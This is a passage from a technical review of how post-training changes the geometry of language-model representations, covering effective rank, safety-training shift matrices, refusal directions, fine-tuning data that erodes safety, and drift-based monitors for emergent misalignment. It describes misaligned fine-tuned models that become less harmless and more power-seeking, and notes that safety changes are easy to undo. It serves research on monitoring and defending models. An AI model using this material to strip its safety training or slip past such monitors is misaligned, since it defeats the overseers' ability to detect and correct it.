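This experiment compares the effective rank of models before SFT, and those models also differ in how much pretraining they have had, so it doesn't test whether expansion during SFT reduces robustness. The reported rise in rank with pretraining also needs explaining, because Li and colleagues find a correlation of −0.62 between effective rank and accuracy on SciQ science questions across checkpoints of the same model. Accuracy usually improves with pretraining, so a steady rise in rank would normally give a positive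 correlation. The two results may come from different parts of the training run.

Li and colleagues explain DPO's effect by analogy with contrastive training, which teaches a model to tell a correct example from incorrect ones. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with a single incorrect example. Contrastive training raises the effective rank of image models, so they expect DPO to do the same in language models.

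For RLVR, Li and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@16 is about 15% and its pass@256 about 92%, so rare solutions count for much more when k is large. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR scored higher than the DPO model at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. This suggests that RLVR made common solutions more reliable but lost some rare ones. The result is only weak evidence that compression caused the loss, because they measured effective rank on web text, not on the mathematics problems.

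### Could measurement error produce the changes?

Li and colleagues plot the effective ranks for Tülu without listing the values, but n and d limit how large the sampling bias can be. For independent Gaussian inputs, sampling lowers the entropy by approximately

(1/2n) Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) / (pᵢ − pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the variance and each term with equal shares is replaced by its limit, pᵢ. The sum is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, and the loss is then d/(2n). With 4,096 dimensions and 15,000 inputs, this is 0.137, so the estimated effective rank would be about 13% too low. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/i, the loss is about 0.05, and a true value of 431 would come out near 410.

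This bias could therefore make the estimates for two checkpoints with the same true effective rank differ by at most about 15%, and by much less if their spectra have similar shapes. The two- to threefold expansion in pretraining is far larger. A change of a few per cent between post-training stages could partly reflect bias, but only if the stage altered the shape of the spectrum. Keeping n at 15,000 for every checkpoint prevents the more serious error of comparing estimates from different sample sizes.

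Li and colleagues found the same pretraining phases when they changed the number of samples and the sequence length for OLMo-2-1B, and when they used other datasets for OLMo and Pythia. They did not report these checks for Tülu. Their error bars come from repeating the measurements on subsets of the texts, so they reflect variation due to the choice of texts but not variation between training runs.

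Massive activations on first tokens are unlikely to explain the changes, because Li and colleagues use only last tokens, and activations at the last layer usually have much more even lengths than those at middle layers. Chat formatting can't explain them, because every checkpoint processes the same plain web text. The results therefore describe how a chat model represents ordinary documents, which may differ from how it represents conversations.

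The choice of text could matter more. RLVR trains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It could spread the representations of mathematics problems over more directions while concentrating those of web documents in fewer. Measurements on web documents alone would then show only the compression.

Random drift could also explain the rise during SFT and DPO, because it raises the effective rank, as isotropic noise does. It would not explain the fall during RLVR.

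The design also can't establish whether the training method causes the fall. The post-training results follow one model line through one order of stages, without repeated seeds or a benign control. Effective rank had already risen during SFT and DPO before it fell during RLVR, so further training of another kind might also have moved it partway back towards its earlier value. RLVR also used different data from the earlier stages, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the data.

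### Does the direction hold in other models?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* that SFT compresses representations. They measured the effective rank divided by d on the same prompts and answers after each of four rounds of SFT. This ratio fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.71 after general instructions, 0.66 after mathematics, 0.63 after code and 0.58 after safety training. The first round lowered it by 4% and all four together by 22%.

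This is weak evidence against expansion. The figures have no error bars and come from one model family that the paper doesn't name. The paper also says scores on the trained tasks improved at every stage, but its table shows a drop from 67.5 to 66.9 after code training. A base value of 0.74 is surprisingly high for an effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues. Wang measured a corresponding value of 0.19 at the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, and only the singular-value version came near 0.7.

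Even if the figures are correct, Liu and colleagues took a different measurement, using every token instead of the last one and prompts with answers instead of web text. They also did most of their training with low-rank adaptation. Any of these differences could change whether representations appear to expand or compress.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* that reinforcement learning can raise or lower effective rank. They trained Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, to operate simple web pages. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table compares the models from their runs with the supervised model they started from.

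| Training | Success rate | Effective rank in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 49.1% | Reference |
| GRPO, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 33.3% | Collapses |
| GRPO, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | Equal or higher |
| GRPO, separate tasks with room to improve | Up by as much as 22 points | Rises |

Effective rank collapsed at one learning rate and didn't fall at all at twice that rate, but the model trained at the higher rate could no longer complete any task. The rise in the last row came with better performance and is the opposite of the RLVR result from Tülu. In an 8-billion-parameter version, effective rank no longer tracked the success rate. Gan and colleagues compared the two failed regimes on nearly 2,000 fixed internal states, so small differences in effective rank between them may be unreliable. The results still show that a verifiable reward alone doesn't determine whether effective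 rank rises or falls.

### How much does each stage change the model?

An effect of post-training should be larger than the variation between runs of the same recipe. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for Qwen3-1.7B, though not for effective rank. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two layers and kept the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together. They defined the distance between two models as the share of links found in only one of them, out of all links found in either.

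| Training | Between two trained models | From base to trained model | Trained models beyond the whole run-to-run range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changed the model more than a new seed did. GRPO did not, although it improved the model's accuracy on its task. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove GRPO had no effect, because every run could have made the same small change.

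They also examined released models from the related Tülu 3 line. The base and SFT models shared 67% of their links, the SFT and DPO models 80%, and the DPO and GRPO models 91%. Two models trained from the same DPO checkpoint with different reinforcement-learning algorithms shared 90%, so the reinforcement-learning stage changed the links about as much as the choice of algorithm did. Effective rank could still fall consistently across such runs, but a fall in a single run could also be normal variation between runs.

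Computing the links on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as retraining with a new seed, so Chen and colleagues withdrew an apparent effect of longer DPO training. Effective rank is probably less sensitive to the choice of GPU, because a tiny numerical change can push a link out of the top 10,000 but barely moves the eigenvalues.

Other measures also show that SFT changes models more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) finds many features that are almost unique to the SFT model and few that are unique to the reinforcement-learning model. But SFT also removes features, so the result doesn't show whether the total dimension grows. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reward-based training largely preserves the directions associated with repetition and with sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless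 of the facts), while SFT moves them, though this can leave the eigenvalues unchanged.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple region around the activations for each concept. During RLVR, the regions of a few concepts became more concentrated at particular layers, while most barely changed. This is compatible with compression, but narrower regions for some concepts don't necessarily reduce the dimension of the whole representation.

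*GRRR* (2026) reports that SFT and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged. The variances of the activations can still change, because they also depend on how the directions that different layers stretch line up. Suppose two layers each double one of two directions and leave the other unchanged, so each layer has singular values 2 and 1. If both layers double the same direction, inputs with variance 1 in each direction produce outputs with variances of 16 and 1, and a participation ratio of 1.12. If the second layer doubles the other direction instead, both output variances are 4 and the participation ratio is 2.

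### Direction, size and explanation

The direction of change is credible for Tülu 3.1 on web text, because using the same inputs and sample size throughout rules out several causes of a false trend. It isn't a general rule about training methods, since Gan and colleagues saw the effective rank rise when reinforcement learning improved their model.

The size of the post-training change is much less certain. Without listed values and repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether the fall during RLVR exceeds the variation between runs.

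The explanation has the least support because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is mainly correlational. Results from pretraining are also evidence against treating a low rank as a sign of lost ability. Cheng and colleagues found that models first trained on formal logic ended with more compressed representations than ordinary models but scored higher on 17 language tasks (87.4% versus 77.3%). Even if RLVR compresses representations, the loss of rare solutions may have a separate cause.

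## Is the change made by safety training confined to a few directions?

The measured change from safety training lies mostly in a few directions, but much of that concentration comes from a single vector that training adds to the activations of both harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers measure the change with the shift matrix, which holds each prompt's activation after training minus its activation before. If training added the same vector to every activation, the matrix would have rank 1. If it moved the activations of 200 prompts equally far, each in a direction unrelated to the others, the 95% threshold rank would be 190. A change confined to a few directions would be easier to monitor but also easier to undo.

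In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Yuki Nakamura compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The inputs were 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and fraud, and 200 harmless factual questions as controls. Nakamura recorded the activation of each prompt's last token, computed the 95% threshold rank of the shift matrix at every hidden layer, and averaged the ranks over layers. The chat versions had been through all of post-training, so the shifts include what the models learned about following instructions and style as well as safety.

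Nakamura first checked the measure on a small network with 128 hidden units. A change planted along one direction gave a rank of 1, ordinary fine-tuning gave about 22, and training that rewarded a spread-out change gave 42 to 51. The rank therefore responds to how concentrated a change is. The small network didn't use chat formatting, so this check doesn't cover it.

### What chat formatting adds

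Nakamura ran both models with and without the chat template (the markers wrapped around a chat model's input) and built four shift matrices to separate the effect of training from that of the template. The table shows the reported ratios converted to numbers of directions.

| Shift measured on harmful prompts | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with markers, minus base model on plain text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
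| Chat model with markers, minus base model with markers | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Chat model with markers, minus chat model on plain text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Matched formats, minus the average shift of the controls | 41 | 43 | 59 |

Matching the formats lowers the rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. Formatting therefore seems to account for most of the directions in the unmatched comparison for Llama, and about half for Gemma and Qwen.

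The unmatched shift is exactly the matched shift plus the change that the markers cause in the base model. That change separates the first two rows of the table, but Nakamura reports the rank of the markers' effect only in the chat model. Some of the change may come from comparing different kinds of token. If the template ends with its own marker, the unmatched comparison subtracts the activation of the prompt's last word, which varies between prompts, from the activation of that fixed marker.

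Matching the formats creates a different problem, because a base model may not be able to handle the chat markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. For such a model, the shift measured with matched formats includes the difference in the two models' ability to handle the format.

Some base models also come with a chat template, while others don't. According to *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base has the same template as its chat version, but Seed-OSS-36B-Base has none of its own. None of the base models tested in that study preferred the reserved turn-marking tokens over ordinary text in the same role, but the instruction-tuned models did, by 0.33 to 7.82 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). Learning to respond to these tokens is therefore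 part of post-training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that chat-specific behaviour is often concentrated at template tokens. Giving the base and chat models the same input removes the effect of different text, but it can't fully separate the effect of formatting from that of training.

Comparing the two models on plain text would help, because the base model wouldn't have to process unfamiliar markers. If the plain-text rank were also between 12 and 17, the low rank would not depend on the markers. Nakamura collected the activations needed for this comparison but doesn't report it. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how chat models refer to themselves, tests both base and instruction-tuned models with and without the template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format.

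### The shared shift

The ranks in the table come from uncentred data. When Nakamura subtracted the average shift before computing the rank, the matched values rose from 12, 17 and 16 to 78, 76 and 80. Most of the concentration therefore comes from one shift that the prompts share.

A short calculation shows why the average has so much influence. Let μ be its share of the total squared length of the shifts, and suppose that the remaining variation is perpendicular to it. To reach 95% of the total, the other directions need to supply only

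1 − 0.05/(1 − μ)

of the remaining variation. If μ is 80%, they need to supply 75% of it, and if μ is 90%, only half. Once μ reaches 95%, the rank is 1 however many directions the rest occupies.

Nakamura's other results suggest that μ is large. At a lower threshold of 80%, the average rank in the middle layers was 1 for Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 for Qwen, so a single direction accounted for at least 80% of the total in most of these layers. The uncentred rank of 12 to 17 is then closer to the number of directions needed to capture 75% or less of the variation between prompts.

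The same calculation raises doubts about the formatting ratio. Suppose the variation around the average shift is spread evenly over 100 directions. If the average shift accounts for 94% of the total, the uncentred rank is 18. If it accounts for 90%, the rank is 51. The ratio of 2.8 is within the range that Nakamura attributes to formatting, yet both matrices have a centred rank of 95. Running the two models in different formats could therefore raise the uncentred rank just by reducing the average shift's share of the total, without adding any directions.

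Nakamura reports no centred rank for the unmatched comparison, so it is unclear whether the factor of 2.0 to 3.9 would persist after centring. The formats should still match, because otherwise the models receive different inputs. But the factor shouldn't be used to correct other studies, especially those that centre their data.

### Is the shared shift about safety?

Shifts for harmless prompts are also concentrated. With matched formats, the uncentred ranks for the 200 factual questions were about 24 for Llama, 34 for Gemma and 18 for Qwen. Nakamura concludes that the leading direction for harmful prompts mostly reflects an average shift that the controls share.

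It is unclear what this common shift represents, and a large average shift needn't have an easily readable meaning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that activation differences can reveal what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on. The same analysis of base and chat versions of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, found no clear difference from the baseline. However, the researchers didn't have the models' real post-training data and used a public dataset instead, so they may have missed some traces.

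To find a direction specific to safety, Nakamura subtracted the controls' average shift from each harmful prompt's shift, then tested whether the leading direction of the remaining shifts matched the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The table gives the absolute cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers.

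| Shift matrix | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched formats | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Matched formats | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Matched formats, controls subtracted | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the formats barely changes the cosine, while subtracting the controls more than doubles it. Part of this increase follows from the algebra. Let r be the refusal direction before rescaling, and let b be the same difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model. After the subtraction, the average row of the shift matrix is exactly r − b. The leading direction of an uncentred matrix tends to follow the average row, which here already contains r.

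If b were perpendicular to r, the cosine between r − b and r would be 0.71 if the two were equally long and 0.89 if b were half as long as r. The values for Llama and Gemma fall within this range. Similar values could therefore arise for prompts unrelated to safety, such as questions about cooking and questions about sport, if the difference between those two groups replaced the "refusal direction".

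The high cosines for Llama and Gemma suggest that post-training changed how these models separate harmful from harmless prompts. If the base models had already separated them in the same way, r − b would be close to zero and could point in any direction. A control with two groups of harmless prompts would show whether the change is larger for harmful content than for other distinctions.

Subtracting the controls also raises the rank to between 41 and 59, close to or above the unmatched values. Nakamura therefore recommends the matched matrix for measuring rank and the control-subtracted matrix for finding the direction. However, the low rank is that of the matched matrix, which is dominated by a shift that isn't specific to safety. The rank is higher in the control-subtracted matrix, which isolates the safety-related direction.

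### Would more prompts raise the centred rank?

The uncentred rank at one middle layer levelled off between 100 and 200 prompts for both Llama and Gemma. The average shift makes this more likely, because even a small sample estimates one dominant direction well.

The centred rank, which has not been tested this way, is more vulnerable to a small sample. The next table compares two possible populations, assuming independent Gaussian rows. For each, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the 95% rank a researcher would expect to measure.

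| Variation around the average shift | True rank | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 100 directions | 95 | 61 | 78 | 86 |
| 90.5% in 10 directions, the rest even over 4,000 | about 1,900 | 42 | 78 | 141 |

With 200 prompts, both populations give a rank of 78, the same as Llama, so the centred rank could be close to the truth or too low by a factor of more than 20. Nakamura's existing data could help tell these cases apart, because random halves of the 200 prompts would give about 61 in one case and 42 in the other.

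Ten directions hold nine tenths of the variation, but the true rank is about 1,900, almost entirely because of the long tail, as in the earlier example of isotropic noise. The corrected participation ratio would be easier to interpret here. It would be close to 12 for this population and 100 for the even population, and 200 prompts are enough to estimate both.

### Low rank without safety

Nakamura also measured shifts for differences unrelated to safety, such as English against French and questions against statements. In the two models tested, Llama and Gemma, these shifts had ranks of about 31 to 37, only 2.7 times the safety rank for Llama and 1.9 times for Gemma. Nakamura concludes that low rank is a general property of concepts that a model represents linearly, and is not by itself a sign of safety training.

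Even the remaining factor of about two may not come from safety. The harmful requests follow the style of one benchmark and may resemble each other more than the prompts for the other concepts do. Similar prompts tend to have similar activations and therefore similar shifts. The generic ranks also appear to come from uncentred matrices, so a longer average shift for harmful prompts could explain the gap. Comparing centred ranks for sets of prompts with equally varied wording would test both explanations.

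Training in general may also favour certain directions. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, explain why this happens for weight matrices that read from the residual stream. Each token's contribution to the gradient is the product of an error signal and that token's activation. The update can therefore only point along directions already present in the activations, and most of the activations' variance lies in a few of these directions. This is true whether the model is learning to refuse requests or to predict web text.

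To test the idea, Ruscio and Thompson measured the share of a weight change that falls within the 50 leading directions of the activations, and compared it with the share for a randomly oriented change. In the query and key matrices, which determine where a model attends, the share was on average 2.08 times that of a random change across 14 comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M, where they could compare post-training with ordinary pretraining.

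| Training of Pythia-410M | Share relative to chance |
|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 3.3 |
| Short run on more text | 6.9 |
| Short run of SFT | 3.5 |
| Short run of DPO | 3.7 |

The three short runs started from the same checkpoint and had the same optimiser, batch size and number of steps. Continued training on text favoured the leading directions more than either kind of post-training did, so this pattern can't be a signature of alignment. The effect is also modest, since with 4,096 dimensions, twice the random share is only 2.4% of the weight change. These results therefore don't show that the updates have low rank. The comparison suggests a control for the shift matrix, which is to train the base model further on ordinary text and measure the rank of the resulting shift on the same harmful prompts.

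Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, using random directions as controls. The leading directions of the weight change made by alignment increased the effect of later fine-tuning more than random directions did, whether the models were trained on harmful answers or on mathematics. Any update along these leading directions seems to have a large effect.

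They also compared activations for three sets of 5,000 prompts, two harmful and one mathematical. If harmful content had its own subspace, the leading directions of the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with those of the mathematics set, but they did not do so consistently. This counts against a large subspace for harmful content, but a small one could still exist. The overlap formula doesn't centre the activations, so an average shared by all three sets could account for much of the overlap and hide a weaker difference. One harmful set consists of harmful requests and the other of hateful statements, so the two also differ in style.

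Directions can influence safety without being specific to it. Nakamura's intervention test found that the leading subspace of the matched shifts affected refusal, but that the directions with the most variance did not always have the most effect on behaviour.

### A fitted map in place of a shift matrix

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, isolated safety training better than a comparison of base and chat models can. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, and trained it to handle jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They then fitted a map from each activation x before this training to the activation afterwards:

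activation after ≈ Wx + b.

W is a d-by-d matrix and b is a fixed vector. The threshold rank of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, counts the directions in which the change depends on the input. If training added the same vector to every prompt's representation, b would equal that vector and W − I would be zero, while an uncentred shift matrix would have rank 1. The shared shift that dominates Nakamura's matrix therefore can't be the reason for a low rank of W − I.

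After supervised safety training, the rank of the change was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising towards the last layer. Pan and colleagues conclude that the change has approximately low rank, with one dominant direction that predicts refusal and several weaker ones that respond to features of particular jailbreaks, such as role-playing.

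The exact ranks are uncertain because there were too few prompts to determine W. The training set had 2,600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, but each row of W has 4,096 unknown entries, so infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly, and these maps can have very different ranks. A fitting procedure biased toward small changes will leave W − I at zero in every direction that the prompts don't cover, which tends to give a low rank. The measured rank therefore depends on the fitting procedure as well as on the safety training. Testing the map on new prompts would show whether it captured a general change.

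The training task could also explain the rank of 1 at the last layer. According to the paper's appendix, supervised training taught the model to label each prompt safe or unsafe, and the activations come from the first generated token. Choosing between two labels requires only one direction. DPO trained the model on whole answers and refusals, and the rank at the last layer was higher. This suggests that the rank depends partly on how varied the required outputs are, whether or not they concern safety.

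Pan and colleagues had no benign control for the rank. A suitable control would be the same model trained to sort harmless prompts into two categories, such as history and science, using the same number of examples. If W − I again had a rank of 1 at the last layer, the low rank would reflect two-way classification in general.

### Does harmful data raise the effective rank?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used such fitted maps to study harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety training. They scored each example by whether its activation was closer to those of harmful answers or to those of refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or 1,000 lowest-scoring examples.

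The scores predicted behaviour well. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 11.25% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark. This rose to 25% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The rate was 52% after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples and 0.75% after fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones.

In all three models, the fitted map had a higher effective rank in later layers after training on the highest-scoring examples than after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Li, Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the harmful requests now produce more varied representations, which compromises safety.

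But the two sets of examples also differ in length and format. For Llama 3, the highest-scoring Alpaca answers averaged 354 tokens and the lowest-scoring ones 47. About half of the high-scoring answers were lists of points, compared with 4 in 1,000 of the low-scoring ones. Training on long, structured answers could change representations in more directions than training on short ones, even if neither affected safety.

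Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring examples also doesn't show which set changed the rank. Since the lowest-scoring examples made Llama 3 safer than it was at the start, they could have lowered the rank while the highest-scoring ones had the same effect on it as random data would. Li, Li and colleagues trained models on random examples for the behavioural tests but don't report those models' effective rank.

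Pan and colleagues computed the rank of W − I, but Li, Li and colleagues describe their measure as the effective rank of W. If fine-tuning changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix, which has the highest possible effective rank because all its singular values are equal. A higher value could therefore mean that the model had changed less. The benchmark's percentages are multiples of 0.25, which implies 400 prompts, so the data determine even less of W than they did for Pan and colleagues.

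The finding that the highest-scoring examples weaken safety is based on the models' answers, so these problems don't affect it. To link that effect to the rank, the researchers would need to compute the rank of W − I for the models trained on random data and for others trained on low-scoring examples with answers as long as the high-scoring ones.

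## Do spectral measures detect emergent misalignment?

There is no good evidence yet that spectral measures detect emergent misalignment. The case for them rests on the hypothesis that misaligned fine-tuning changes a model along only a few directions, while benign fine-tuning of the same size changes it along many. If both parts are true, a low-rank change would be a warning sign that required no examples of bad behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns only the claim about misaligned fine-tuning.

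### Where the hypothesis comes from

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share a direction in activation space. They also found that removing this direction from a model's activations suppresses misaligned answers, even when the direction comes from another model. Other work showed that a rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Gupta (*The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, 2026) bases the low-rank hypothesis on these results but calls it an assumption that still needs testing.

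The shared direction is weaker support than it seems, because Soligo and colleagues found it by subtracting one average activation from another, which gives a single vector however many directions the change occupies. They also caution that the direction a minimal adapter writes into the activations is almost perpendicular to the shared direction (cosine 0.04). A concentrated change to the weights and a shared direction in the activations are therefore separate findings. A rank-1 change can be enough to cause misalignment even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce one.

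Misaligned models also seem to share components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads (the parallel units within attention layers) by how far each moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the finance model's top five heads with the original model's versions cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads from the same layers gave 55.3%.

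This is good evidence that the heads affect the behaviour, though it comes from only nine prompts. It is weaker evidence of a common trace, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The benign comparison used only ten pairs. In a model trained on sound medical advice, replacing the medical model's five heads barely changed the preference for misaligned answers.

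*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares aligned and misaligned fine-tuning in four models. Only 7–27% of the features found by sparse autoencoders shifted under either kind of training, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the shift. The meanings of the features, which a spectral measure would not capture, were more informative. Misaligned training amplified features for manipulation and sarcasm and suppressed those for refusal and empathy.

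### One axis for four models

Nghiem and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of this kind of drift, tracking Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B along seven trait directions. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They averaged the 150 activations from each set of prompts, then took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the trait direction.

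At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. They divided the result by the length of the starting average, because typical activation lengths differed about 80-fold between models. This gives each checkpoint a drift vector of seven numbers, one per direction.

Every model was trained with three seeds on each of four datasets: insecure code, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school mathematics. In a principal component analysis of the 48 final drift vectors, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance. Movement along this axis corresponded to less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

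This percentage describes how runs differ from one another, whereas the participation ratio summarises how one model's activations vary across prompts.

### Three checks on the axis

The seven trait directions overlap, so one movement can register on several of them and create a dominant axis. Nghiem and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

First, they analysed the drift in each model's full activation space, without the trait directions. The leading axis explained between 36.9% and 77.9% of the variance, and the top five explained at least 96.9%. When they replaced each drift with a random one of the same length, the 95th percentile of the leading axis's share was only 12.8% to 24.2%.

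Second, they whitened the seven coordinates, which removes the overlap between the trait directions. The leading axis still explained 67.2% to 98.3% within single models, but its share for all four models together fell from 78.6% to 56.9%. In whitened coordinates, random drifts of equal length would give about 24% if all 48 were independent, and more if their lengths varied. Overlap therefore accounts for part of the original 78.6%, but probably not all of it.

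Third, they projected random drifts of matched length onto the original trait directions. Within single models, the observed share of variance on one axis exceeded the 95th percentile for random drifts by 16.5 to 27.9 percentage points. For the pooled data, that percentile was 54.5%, so random movement can put more than half of the variance on one axis in this coordinate system.

Each run's random drift had an independent direction, but the real drifts are not independent. When Nghiem and colleagues later trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the drifts from different seeds had cosines of at least 0.973. If the drifts from the adapter runs were as similar, the study has about four distinct drifts per model rather than twelve, or about 16 in total rather than 48.

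This matters most for the first check. Four points span at most three directions after centring, so the leading axis must explain at least a third of their variance. Mistral's 36.9% is barely above that minimum. The figure rises when some datasets move the model farther than others. Suppose four datasets move a model in perpendicular directions, one of them three times as far as the others. The leading axis then explains 78% of the variance if the three seeds agree exactly, but about 27% if every seed has its own direction. Gemma's observed value was 77.9%, and the 95th percentile of its null was 24.2%. The first check therefore can't show that different datasets move a model in related directions.

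Adding datasets is a better test than adding seeds. With three more datasets, the axis explained 80.8% and had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original axis. The axis seems stable across training data, but any claim about language models in general still rests on four models.

### Benign training moves along the same axis

The dominant axis is not specific to harm, and this result decides whether spectral measures detect emergent misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset moved the model in the same direction, with cosines of about 0.98 to the axis. Training on mathematics and training on bad medical advice differed only in how far they moved the model. In Mistral and Qwen, benign training was less closely aligned with the axis, so direction helped somewhat to distinguish it from harmful training.

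Distance along the axis is not enough to detect emergent misalignment either. Two Llama runs moved equally far, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2% of the time. The difference is about four standard errors, so the small number of test questions is unlikely to explain it.

Nghiem and colleagues confirmed in a matched experiment that benign training can cause a large drift. For each seed, they took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports and fine-tuned each model on either reckless or safety-conscious answers. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, and the safe answers produced at most 0.46%. Yet safe training caused 72% as much drift as reckless training in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. Both kinds of training moved the models along the main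 axis.

Concentration along one axis therefore doesn't separate harmful from benign training in these models. This contradicts the second half of the hypothesis, at least for changes in the average activation. Harmful and benign training might still differ in how activations vary around that average, which the study did not measure.

The usual spectral measures would also miss the drift that Nghiem and colleagues found, because it is a change in the mean over prompts, which centring removes.

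Spectra also don't show the sign of a change. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training instead of teaching new behaviour. In an example from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the misaligned model and the base model assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one. If misalignment reverses part of the alignment training, the two shift matrices could be equal and opposite, and would then have the same singular values.

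Giordani also reports that the same insecure code produces opposing gradients depending on whether the user's request gives a legitimate reason for it. This is weaker evidence because the comparison first subtracts the mean gradient, which can make similar gradients point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

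### What the seven numbers can detect

The full set of seven numbers works well as a detector, although the main axis fails. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the drift vector. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares monitors of the same kind that use other inputs, most of them with the prediction method that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

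| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Distance along the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal directions of the drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
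| Size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The method in the fourth row is the closest to a spectral method because it chooses directions by variance rather than meaning. It ranked checkpoints almost as well as the trait directions but missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints at the chosen threshold. Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

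The AUROC of 0.989 calls for some caution because the 468 checkpoints come from 36 runs, and all 12 runs on one of the three datasets stayed safe. Much of the task is therefore telling late checkpoints from early ones, or harmful advice from number sequences. The prediction method also matters. Gradient boosting, another way to combine decision trees, had nearly the same AUROC but flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints.

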